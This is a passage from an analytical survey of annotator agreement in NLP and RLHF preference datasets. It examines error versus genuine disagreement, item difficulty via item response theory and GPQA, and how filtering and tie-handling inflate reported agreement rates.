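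How much of the variation was valid depends on who decides. Assuming every item keeps at least one label, the raters began with 378 extra labels. They stood by 249 of these, but their peers accepted only 142. Error therefore made up about a third of the apparent variation by the raters' own judgment, and about three fifths by their peers'. The two standards differed on the newspaper item, where the rater who had called the statement definitely incorrect changed their mind, but two others still found the explanation reasonable.

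Both counts could be wrong. A rater who still misunderstands an item will keep the wrong label, and a rater who sees that three people gave another answer may abandon a defensible one. The proportions also apply only to items like these, which came from a dataset of narrow votes.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of each method's top 100 were errors.

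| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Random order | 15 |
| Three methods that track how a small model learns each label | 18–24 |
| GPT-3.5, given the explanations | 21 |
| Fewest votes from the 100 crowdworkers in ChaosNLI | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four raters | 42 |
| GPT-4, given the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other raters | 47 |

Even with the best method, deleting the 100 labels it ranked most likely to be wrong would remove more valid labels than errors. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better.

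The researchers take the table as evidence that a few trained raters find errors better than 100 crowdworkers. But their definition of an error favours counts based on the four raters. A label is an error only if every rater who gave it has a change of mind, which takes one change for a label from one rater and four for a label from all four. Raters failed to stand by 11% of their explanations. If these changes of mind were independent, 11% of labels with one supporter would count as errors, but only about 1% of those with two.

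### Comparing the words that raters marked

Writing explanations takes time, so some projects instead ask raters to mark the words that led to their label. Each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain has labels from three crowdworkers, who chose between hate speech, offensive and normal, and marked the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses these marks to argue that raters disagree because they draw the line between offensive language and hate speech in different places.

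Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of those (43%), they used only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues regard this as a concentration of disagreement, but there are only three pairs of labels to confuse, so one pair could easily account for 43% of the cases.

Muhumuza and colleagues' main evidence is the overlap between the words two raters marked, calculated as the number both marked divided by the number either marked. If one rater marks six words and another marks five, with three in common, the overlap is 3/8, or 0.375. On posts where raters split between hate speech and offensive, 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels had an overlap of at least 0.3, and 58.2% had at least 0.5. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. The researchers conclude that most of these raters read the same content but applied different thresholds, which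 they consider more likely than carelessness.

Average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose the same label (0.568) and pairs who chose different ones (0.586). This is some evidence that the dissenting raters had read the posts, because people who mark words without reading should overlap less with everyone else. But they could still have chosen the wrong label. Someone who marks a slur and then clicks the wrong button will overlap heavily with the other raters, as will someone who has forgotten how the instructions define hate speech. A hurried rater who notices only the slur will probably mark it too.

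An overlap of 0.3 is also easy to reach by chance in short posts. Two people who each mark six words of a ten-word post at random will reach it 93% of the time. They would seldom reach it in a long post if they marked only a few words. The paper doesn't report how much overlap random marking would produce in these posts, so the 73.1% is hard to interpret.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise, and that a 2–1 vote could mean that one person misread the post. The dataset allows a better test because it records who gave each label, and 106 raters labelled at least 50 of the training posts. If people have different thresholds, some raters should choose "hate speech" more often than others across many posts. Random slips would not produce this pattern, although a lasting misunderstanding of the definition could.

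### Rewriting the instructions

If raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, clearer ones should increase agreement, as they did when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote theirs. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite a study of machine translation in which detailed instructions increased agreement. They also mention image raters who disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, a question that one sentence in the instructions could settle.

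However, people can agree on an arbitrary rule. If new instructions state that anyone wearing headphones is listening to music, raters will call the statement about the woman on the bench definitely correct, though 93 of 100 people judged otherwise. A rise in agreement therefore shows that the old instructions left a question open, but not that the raters in the minority had been wrong.

New wording can also change what people think they are deciding. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, who asked some people whether an outfit had certain features and others whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features, perhaps because a violation has consequences for someone.

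A fair test of clearer instructions is to give the items to new raters, with a random half using the old instructions and the rest using the new ones. This separates the effect of the instructions from the effect of changing the raters. If raters still disagree under the clearer instructions, the builder can look for another cause.

### Adjudicators who disagree

Many dataset builders send items that raters disagree on to an expert and treat the expert's answer as final. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, checked how well such experts agree. They collected chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, and asked raters to look for factual errors in each section of an answer. GPT-5 then searched for errors the raters had missed. Medical experts and fact-checkers adjudicated 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the raters had disagreed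 with each other or with GPT-5. Two medical experts or two fact-checkers reviewed some of the sections separately.

| | Two medical experts | Two fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Neither found an error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 (19%) | 66 (33%) |

The medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections, but they reported errors so often that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, so their alpha was only 0.05. If every section has a right answer, one of the two raters was wrong each time they disagreed, so the average error rate was at least 10% for the experts and at least 16% for the fact-checkers. These were contested sections, and adjudicators might agree more on ordinary ones.

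Some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what counts as an error. Adjudicators sometimes counted a false citation or missing information as an error, though the original raters' instructions had not asked for either. The medical experts also said they needed more research in 12% of their initial judgements. All the adjudicators read comments from the raters and GPT-5 before they finished, which may have influenced them. Cecil and Freedman can't tell how many disagreements were simple slips, such as a wrong click. They note that tighter guidelines might make the labels more consistent but could also define accuracy more narrowly than the ordinary meaning of "correct".

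How well GPT-5 seemed to perform depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all the original raters agreed, 2% of the errors it flagged counted as real. When they added the medical experts' decisions, 90% did. Some of that increase comes from the review method, because the experts reviewed sections that GPT-5 had flagged and could read its comments.

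### The dispute over majority labels

Perspectivist researchers argue against treating disagreement as noise. Plank uses the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because several answers are plausible, and distinguishes these from errors such as attention slips. Fleisig and colleagues add that a dissenting rater can be the best informed, since someone from the community a comment targets may understand it better than the other raters do.

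A majority vote can almost completely erase the view of a minority of raters. Suppose 20% of a rater pool find a comment abusive and the rest find it harmless. The majority label will be "harmless" 90% of the time with three randomly chosen raters, 94% of the time with five, and almost always with a much larger panel. A model trained on that label will learn that the comment is harmless, without any information that a fifth of the pool found it abusive.

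In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data labelling and conclude that builders manufacture a single truth through their choices of raters, instructions and voting rules. They also warn that badly paid workers may give the answer they think the client wants because they risk losing income if they don't, so even unanimous labels could hide disagreement. Their review is a strong account of how this can happen, but a review of themes in the literature can't show how much of the disagreement in a particular dataset is meaningful.

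Opponents argue that a label needs a rule, because without one nobody knows which question the raters answered. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe an early debate over this in language inference. In 2005, Zaenen and colleagues asked for a more precise definition of the task, including how much world knowledge a reader may use. Manning replied in 2006 that raters should judge as people naturally do. Most later datasets use Manning's approach, and so do Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who accept that a precise definition may be impractical and that a natural task may be ill-defined.

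The case for rules is stronger when mistakes are common. Keeping every vote means keeping the careless ones, and the raters in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study rejected 15% of their own labels after rereading the reasons. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist methods will have limited use until builders can check quality without removing disagreement. Plank accepts that a single true label makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is.

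The argument for a single label is persuasive when something other than opinion settles the question. A program either passes a valid test or fails it, and a drug dose doesn't become safe because three of five raters approve it. On such items, a split vote is a reason to look for better evidence. The perspectivist argument is persuasive when the question is about people's own reactions, such as whether a joke offends them or, in one of Munir and colleagues' examples, whether a street feels safe. Women and men may answer that differently without either group being wrong, and a majority label would mainly reflect who was in the pool. Choosing between two chatbot answers can involve both kinds of question, since one answer may be more accurate and the other more pleasant to read.

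Content moderation falls between the two. Once a platform has a written policy, the label should follow from it, and disagreement mostly means that the wording is unclear or that raters have misapplied the policy. But the policy depends on values, and a majority vote among crowdworkers is a poor way to choose them. For language inference, how to treat disagreement depends on how the labels will be used. A builder needs the spread of answers to predict what readers will take from a sentence, but needs a strict definition to test logical reasoning.

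Even when a dataset keeps every rater's label, a moderator still has to remove a post or leave it up. The dataset's builder can publish a separate rule for turning the labels into a decision, such as sending a post for review if at least a fifth of raters call it abusive. Someone who disagrees with that rule can then apply another one to the same labels.

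## Whether items that raters agree on are easy

Raters can agree on the right label for an item that isn't easy. "Easy" has several meanings, and a dataset builder needs different information to check each one.

| An item is easy if | Information needed to check this |
| --- | --- |
| most raters get it right | raters' labels and an answer key |
| experts get it right | experts' labels and an answer key |
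| raters label it quickly | a record of their times |
| raters feel sure of the answer | their confidence ratings |
| a model gets it right | the model's answers and an answer key |

Agreement shows only how concentrated the raters' votes are on one label, so it doesn't directly measure how easy an item is. Without an answer key, a dataset builder has to assume that the most popular label is right. Under that assumption, agreement measures how easy the item is for people like the raters, but it may be easier or harder for others.

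### Item response theory

Exam designers measure difficulty with item response theory, which puts people and questions on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. Someone one point above it is right 73% of the time, and someone two points below it 12% of the time.

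Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, used a version with two more numbers for each item:

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here a is how sharply the probability rises with ability, and c is the probability that someone with very low ability gets the item right by guessing. A person whose ability equals the difficulty b has a 50% chance of getting the item right only if c is zero, though Lalor and colleagues describe b as the ability that gives a 50% chance. If c is one third, as with blind guessing among three options, that person's chance is 67%.

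These models need an answer key because they treat every response as right or wrong. With a key, they can distinguish items that have the same rate of agreement. Suppose everyone has an ability of zero. Under the Rasch model, an item that 80% of people get right has a difficulty of −1.39, and the puzzle about Anne, which 20% get right, has a difficulty of 1.39. If everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, two people match 68% of the time on both items. GLAD estimates difficulty without a key, but only by assuming that competent raters are never worse than chance.

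Lalor and colleagues used answers from about 1,000 crowdworkers to 180 textual entailment items, and had 1,000 crowdworkers judge the sentiment of 134 sentences from film reviews. An item that asks whether a girl eating a sucker is a child eating candy had a difficulty of −2.74. Another item, with a difficulty of 0.51, asks whether people watching a tournament in a stadium are sitting outside on the grass. Its reference label is "definitely incorrect", but some stadiums have lawn seating.

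They then trained three kinds of neural network on training sets ranging from 100 examples to the full data, and tested them on the same items. The networks were more likely to be right on items that people found easy, regardless of the amount of training data, and they improved faster on those items as the data increased. On the hardest sentiment items, two of the three networks got worse with more data.

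This is fairly direct evidence that agreement in a large crowd predicts which items are easy for a model, because the entailment key came from earlier raters' votes. An item was "easy" if the new crowd agreed with the old one. But the networks were also trained on crowd labels, so we would expect them to do best on items that crowds label consistently. The result may not hold for tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on raters' judgments.

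The answer key can also make an item look harder than it is. Crowdworkers could call a sentence neutral, but Lalor and colleagues counted "neutral" as positive. One review describes a film as "a sleepy afternoon rental" that "gets the job done". Its reference label is negative, so anyone who called it neutral was marked wrong, and its difficulty is 1.78.

### Comparing the crowd with experts

Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, compare the phrases that crowdworkers and experts marked in summaries of clinical trials as describing the participants, treatments or outcomes. They define a sentence as easy if the crowdworkers marked the same words as the experts, and hard if they marked different ones.

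The correlation between this difficulty score and agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.34 for participants, 0.30 for treatments and 0.31 for outcomes. Agreement therefore accounts for only 9% to 12% of the variation in difficulty. Yang and colleagues conclude that agreement and difficulty are quite distinct.

Their definition of difficulty makes some of this gap inevitable. Crowdworkers on this task seldom marked the wrong phrases but often missed the right ones. When they all miss the same phrase, they agree with each other, but the sentence gets the highest possible difficulty score. If difficulty were defined by time or confidence, the same sentence might count as easy, because workers don't hesitate over a phrase they haven't noticed.

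Other choices probably made the correlations too low. Experts had labelled only 191 summaries, so Yang and colleagues calculated the correlations on 4,741 others, replacing expert labels with the predictions of a program trained on crowd labels. They acknowledge that some sentences got the maximum score because the program made mistakes. On the summaries that experts had labelled, difficulty scores based on the program's predictions correlated at 0.57 to 0.71 with scores based on expert labels. If the program's errors were unrelated to agreement among the crowdworkers, the correlations with real expert labels would be about 0.4 to 0.6.

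The calculation also leaves out sentences in which the program found nothing to mark. Most of those were probably easy sentences that raters agreed on, so including them would have strengthened the relationship. Agreement seems to be some evidence of a sentence's difficulty on this task, but much weaker evidence than a comparison with experts. Yang and colleagues also used each score to weight sentences in training. Weighting by difficulty raised the resulting model's F1 score by 2.8 to 4.8 points, compared with 0.2 to 1.7 points for weighting by agreement.

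### Easy for experts, hard for everyone else

A misleading item can look easy because raters agree on it, answer quickly and feel confident, as Koriat's students did. Experts can also share wrong answers. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions, most of which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong. The clinicians could search online and read GPT-4's argument, and they spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. One clinician, who answered all 319, chose the same answer as GPT-4 on about 201 of them, but only 64 of GPT-4's answers matched the key. So this clinician and GPT-4 shared at least 137 answers that were wrong according to the key. Some of the key's answers may be wrong, or may reflect American practice where the clinicians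 followed British practice.

Experts can also agree on items that other people can't solve. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Other experts, who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after leaving out cases that they later identified as mistakes.

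If all the questions were equally hard and people spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, two outsiders would choose the same answer 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Two experts would do so 46% of the time. The agreement rate reflects how hard the questions are for the group that answers them.

The Diamond subset of GPQA contains the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. A builder who saw only the experts' answers would find perfect agreement and might call the questions easy. The outsiders' answers alone would be enough to tell that the questions were hard, unless the outsiders had all chosen the same wrong option.

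The selection rule makes the questions look easier for experts than they are, because two experts who guess will both choose the right option 1 time in 16. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, reports 69.7% accuracy for human experts on Diamond and credits the figure to the GPQA paper. The experts whose answers selected the questions were right on all of them, so the figure can't be theirs. If it comes from other experts, they missed about three in ten of the questions that two experts had both answered correctly.

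Recchia and colleagues later had 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, review the Diamond questions. The researchers marked seven questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. The true number of faulty questions could be higher, since the specialists worked from a version of the writer's explanation and could have been persuaded by it.

Models now do far better on Diamond than the outsiders did. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The same page gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 65%, but that figure is for the full set of 448 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because the scores no longer distinguish them. A model that matched the key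 on everything except the seven doubtful questions would score 96.5%, so there may be little room left to improve.

### Time and confidence

Even without an answer key, builders can time raters and ask how sure they are. Raters usually agree more when they are confident. In *VeriTrail* (2025), raters judged whether source articles supported a series of claims. Alpha was 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the rest. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three raters chose between the two options in each of 150 pairs. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109.

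Filtering for agreement does not necessarily select items that feel easier. *PADMÉ* also used models to filter the pairs, which raised agreement, but average confidence changed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. The sample was too small to detect a change of less than about 0.20, so a modest effect is still possible.

Confidence and agreement can also be almost unrelated. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three people scored how subjective texts were, and the correlation between their confidence and the size of their disagreements was only −0.09. On a task like this, raters may each be certain of their scores but use the scale differently.

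How long raters take is a weaker sign of agreement than how confident they are. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's reading as they chose between answers, and found that raters who disagreed with each other read about 7% more slowly than those who agreed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the time between one label and the next was nearly the same whether all, most or none of the raters agreed on a tweet. Raters also sped up with practice, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled techniques of social influence also became faster, but their agreement barely changed (alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327). A builder who uses time to measure difficulty should therefore compare items that the same person labelled at about the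 same stage.

Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, divided tweets about a US presidential debate into easy and difficult ones by adding up agreement, labelling speed and a simple program's certainty. They then trained programs to predict the labels each student had given. Among tweets that students labelled after their first 25, programs trained on easy tweets did better in 36 of 54 comparisons, worse in 6 and equally well in 12. Räbiger and colleagues infer that the labels on easy tweets are more reliable. But they tested each program on tweets of the same difficulty as its training tweets, and a similar program's certainty had helped decide which tweets were easy. The programs trained on easy tweets could therefore have done better even if the students had labelled both groups equally well.

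Disagreement isn't always concentrated on hard items. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) examined three rounds of labels that one person had given months apart. Passages that got a different label in each round were 12% to 28% rarer than they would have been if the same amount of disagreement had been spread at random across the passages. These are only one person's labels, but if a few hard passages had caused most of the inconsistency, we would expect such passages to be more common than chance.

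*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), by contrast, attributes disagreement between people who scored answers to health questions mainly to the difficulty of the questions. It does so because differences between questions accounted for about 34% of the variation in scores, and differences between raters for about 1%. However, those percentages don't measure disagreement. If every rater gave high scores to answers to one question and low scores to answers to another, the question would explain most of the variation even though the raters agreed perfectly. Kappas ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 across questions, which is better evidence that some questions were harder to score than others.

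### Easy for people and easy for models

Studies that compare models with people often use someone's judgement of difficulty instead of people's results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. They compared the resulting difficulty estimates with measures such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and answer length. Most correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on competition maths problems, but the same measure had a correlation of −0.28 on a set of questions from many subjects.

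*RIDE* (2025) found a closer match. Human difficulty ratings for 2,000 maths questions had a correlation of −0.52 with the accuracy of 35 models, so the models tended to do worse on questions that people had rated as harder.

None of these measures is the share of people who get an item right, so weak correlations with them don't contradict what Lalor and colleagues found. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses that share for 339 maths questions from South Korea's national university entrance exam. The students' error rate helped predict models' accuracy beyond what a question's points, topic, length and use of a figure could predict. A builder who wants to know which questions models will get wrong may therefore learn more from people's answers than from an expert's guess at the difficulty.

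Asking models how hard an item is for people works less well. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of difficulty matched each other better than they matched students' results, and advanced models overestimated the students. So models can also agree that an item is easy because they share an error. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to have models sit exams in place of students. The models often preserve much of the order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between tests. Ten models consistently made 1,031 questions from a Brazilian exam look too easy.

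Models can also do well on items that people disagree about. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) describes a competition in judging which stories are most alike. Human agreement was low, with an alpha of about 0.3 in two separate checks by competing teams. Yet most systems matched the human label on most items. One team reported that language models matched the reference labels better than its own human raters did, although it had relabelled only 39 examples. Discarding items with low human agreement could therefore remove many that are easy for models.

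### When agreement can stand in for easiness

Agreement is a fair sign that an item is easy if misleading items are rare and the dataset's builder wants to know what is easy for people like the raters. Suppose 60% of a yes-or-no dataset is easy, 25% hard, 10% ambiguous and 5% misleading, and five raters vote on each kind as in the first section's example. They will be unanimous on about 515 of every 1,000 items, and 90% of those will be easy. If misleading items make up 20% of the dataset and easy ones 45%, only 75% of the unanimous items will be easy.

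A split vote is less informative about difficulty. In the dataset with few misleading items, the raters split on about 485 of every 1,000 items, and 136 of those are easy items that a rater got wrong. A builder who treated every split item as hard would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

For any other group, the builder should test a sample. If the items are meant to be easy for nurses, for example, a few nurses could answer 100 unanimous items and 100 split ones whose answers the builder has confirmed independently. If the nurses do much better on the unanimous items, the original raters' agreement is a useful guide to which other items in the dataset are easy for nurses. The same test works for a model, but the builder has to repeat it when the model changes, since GPT-4 failed most of the Diamond questions and the best models now find them easy.

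## What agreement rates in alignment datasets show

Developers who train language models with human feedback (RLHF) usually collect it by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Most of these preference pairs have no answer key, so the agreement rate between raters is often the only published evidence of how good the labels are.

### Published rates from 2019 to 2026

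In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they compared two summaries at a time. The researchers trained these raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers gave their main raters a screening test and later hired a second group without testing them.

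For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic chose crowdworkers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, and checked only afterwards how often their choices matched the researchers'. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, with ties either counted or left out. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a pair of raters earned a full point for a match and half a point if only one of them called a tie.

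Later work covers more kinds of judgement. Raters for *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *RMB* (2024) judged helpfulness and harm separately. Raters for *HREF* (2024) and *TaP* (2025) compared answers to general instructions, and raters for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of two arguments. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained employees with members of the public. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers labelled every pair.

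| Work | Whose labels | Ties | Agreement from guessing | Reported agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | two researchers | none | 25% | about 60% |
| | researcher and hired rater | none | 25% | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | two hired raters | left out | 50% | 72% |
| | researcher and hired rater, one model's summaries | left out | 50% | 77% |
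| | two researchers, same summaries | left out | 50% | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | two screened raters | — | 50% | 72.6% |
| | two unscreened raters | — | 50% | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | researcher and crowdworker | — | 50% | about 63% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | two raters | half a point | 50–56% | 72% |
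| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers | — | 50% | 69% (helpfulness), 67% (safety) |
| *RMB* | students | — | 50% | 70% (helpfulness), 86% (harmlessness) |
| *HREF* | one rater and the other three | 5% of labels | about 50% | 67% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | employees and outsiders | counted | 33% | 70% |
| *TaP* | two raters | counted | 33% | nearly 80% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | two raters | — | 50% | 56% |
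| Jha, on MultiPref | two experts | counted | 33% | 50% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | the same person twice | a switch to a tie counts as a mismatch | under 50% | 68% |

A dash means that the passage that reports the rate does not mention ties. The figure for guessing then assumes two options. Where ties count, it assumes people choose evenly among three options.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

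The same labels can give very different agreement rates depending on how ties are counted. The employees and outsiders in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs, counting matching ties as agreement. The paper also reports a rate of 77% when only verdicts that name a winner count, with opposite winners on 6.5% of pairs. The other 16.5% are presumably pairs that one group called a tie. Excluding them would raise agreement to 77 / (77 + 6.5), or 92%.

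Agreement rates also depend on how different the two answers are. If 60% of people prefer one answer, two careful people chosen at random will match on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of such pairs. If 95% prefer it, they will match on 90.5%. Two people flipping coins would match on 50% in both cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues use this in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) to show why comparing a rater with an expert is a weak test of the rater when the two answers are close. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, a dataset builder would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones.

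In the 2020 summary comparisons, raters agreed less on harder items. Hired raters matched researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and on about 85% of the easiest, but the lower figure is for the weakest raters and the higher one is for the best. Researchers matched each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia. Their kappa was 0.52 overall and 0.78 on replies from two models of clearly different quality.

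A majority is also easier to match than a single person, because voting cancels out individual quirks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority 72% of the time, while two people matched each other only 56% of the time. The 16-point gap doesn't measure the model's advantage over people, because only the model was compared with a majority. A closer comparison is that 65% of raters, on average, sided with the majority, although this figure counts each rater's own vote towards the majority. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by scoring both people and a model against an average of human ratings. The model still did better, with an alpha of 0.583 against 0.320 for people.

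Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. When crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* gave one overall verdict instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately, agreement fell to 62%. Two people can agree that one answer is more helpful and the other safer, yet disagree about which matters more.

High agreement can also mean little when nearly all labels are the same, as with the texts about commercial issues. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a rater accepted all 200 pairs and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, but kappa was zero.

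### Rates measured after filtering

Some of the highest published agreement figures are for labels that remained after the dataset's builders removed disagreements. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five labels for most pairs of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no option for a tie. They measured agreement at three stages, using a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones.

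| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- |
| All labels | 0.489 |
| The three most similar labels for each pair, without the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average label rounded to zero | 0.878 |

For example, if raters scored a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, the researchers kept −1, 2 and 3. Those three scores span four points, so the researchers dropped the pair.

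Keeping only the most similar labels raises agreement even when the labels contain no information. Suppose five people choose between two answers by flipping coins. At least three coins must match, so a dataset builder who keeps the three most similar labels will always report 100% agreement. The effect is weaker but still present on a six-point scale.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered a newer set of 40,476 pairs in the same way and reported a weighted kappa of 0.890. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, but they give no figure for the raw labels, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. They compare the 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset, but the older figure leaves out pairs that averaged zero and the new one includes them. With those pairs included, the older figure is 0.843.

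In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each label. Reviewers see the label they are checking, so the higher figure partly measures how well they enforced a common standard.

Keeping only the items on which raters agree may leave a small part of the data. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognizing emotions in video, had three people compare two descriptions of each of 1,000 videos, with ties allowed. It kept the 380 videos on which the raters reached "consensus", a term it doesn't define. The term must mean that all three agreed, because even random guesses among the three options would produce a majority on 78% of the videos, and only 38% were kept. The raters therefore disagreed about the other 620 videos, which the test set leaves out.

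### What 63% agreement leaves open

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is too high for guessing, but very different datasets could produce it. Suppose each pair has a better answer and every rater has the same chance of picking it on every pair. The formula for two equally accurate raters then gives an accuracy of (1 + √0.26) / 2, or 75.5%. When two such raters agree, they are right with probability 0.755² / 0.63, or 90%.

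Now suppose that all raters pick the better answer on the same 26% of pairs and flip coins on the rest. Two raters still agree on 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 63% of pairs, but nearly 60% of those agreements come from coin flips. Both raters choose the better answer on only a quarter of the coin-flip pairs, so an agreed label is right with probability (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.25) / 0.63, or 71%.

| | Same accuracy on every pair | Settled pairs and coin flips |
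| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater's label is right | 75.5% | 63% |
| A label is right when two raters agree | 90% | 71% |
| A label is right when five raters agree | 99.6% | 92% |
| Three raters are unanimous | 44.5% of pairs | 44.5% of pairs |
| Four raters split evenly | 21% of pairs | 28% of pairs |

Adding a third rater doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because with only two options, how often two raters agree determines how often three are unanimous. Telling the cases apart takes at least four raters per item.

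Both cases may be wrong for Anthropic's data, because its agreement rate compares researchers with crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. Both calculations also leave out answers that mislead most raters, such as the persuasive ones in the study by Wen and colleagues. Such answers would make the agreed labels less accurate than the table suggests.

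The summary data from 2020 offer a rough test of why raters disagree. Two hired raters matched 72% of the time, and a single rater also matched a researcher 72% of the time on the part of the data with enough shared labels. The majority of three raters matched a researcher 77% of the time. That figure would have been 78% if everyone had the same accuracy on every pair, and 72% if the disagreements were all coin flips. This suggests that the disagreements were mostly individual mistakes, which a vote can correct. However, the margins of error on such rates are a few points, and the researchers could also be wrong.

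### Causes of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree about answers. With help from the datasets' creators, they obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels for HelpSteer2 pairs that had been removed because raters disagreed. Raters preferred different answers, with at least one rater feeling strongly, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

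The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The answers use different formats, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request is unclear, and each answer reads it differently | 20% | 22% |
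| The choice is a matter of taste, as with a poem | 14% | 22% |
| The answers assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| The answers differ on a question of safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| The answers differ on what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
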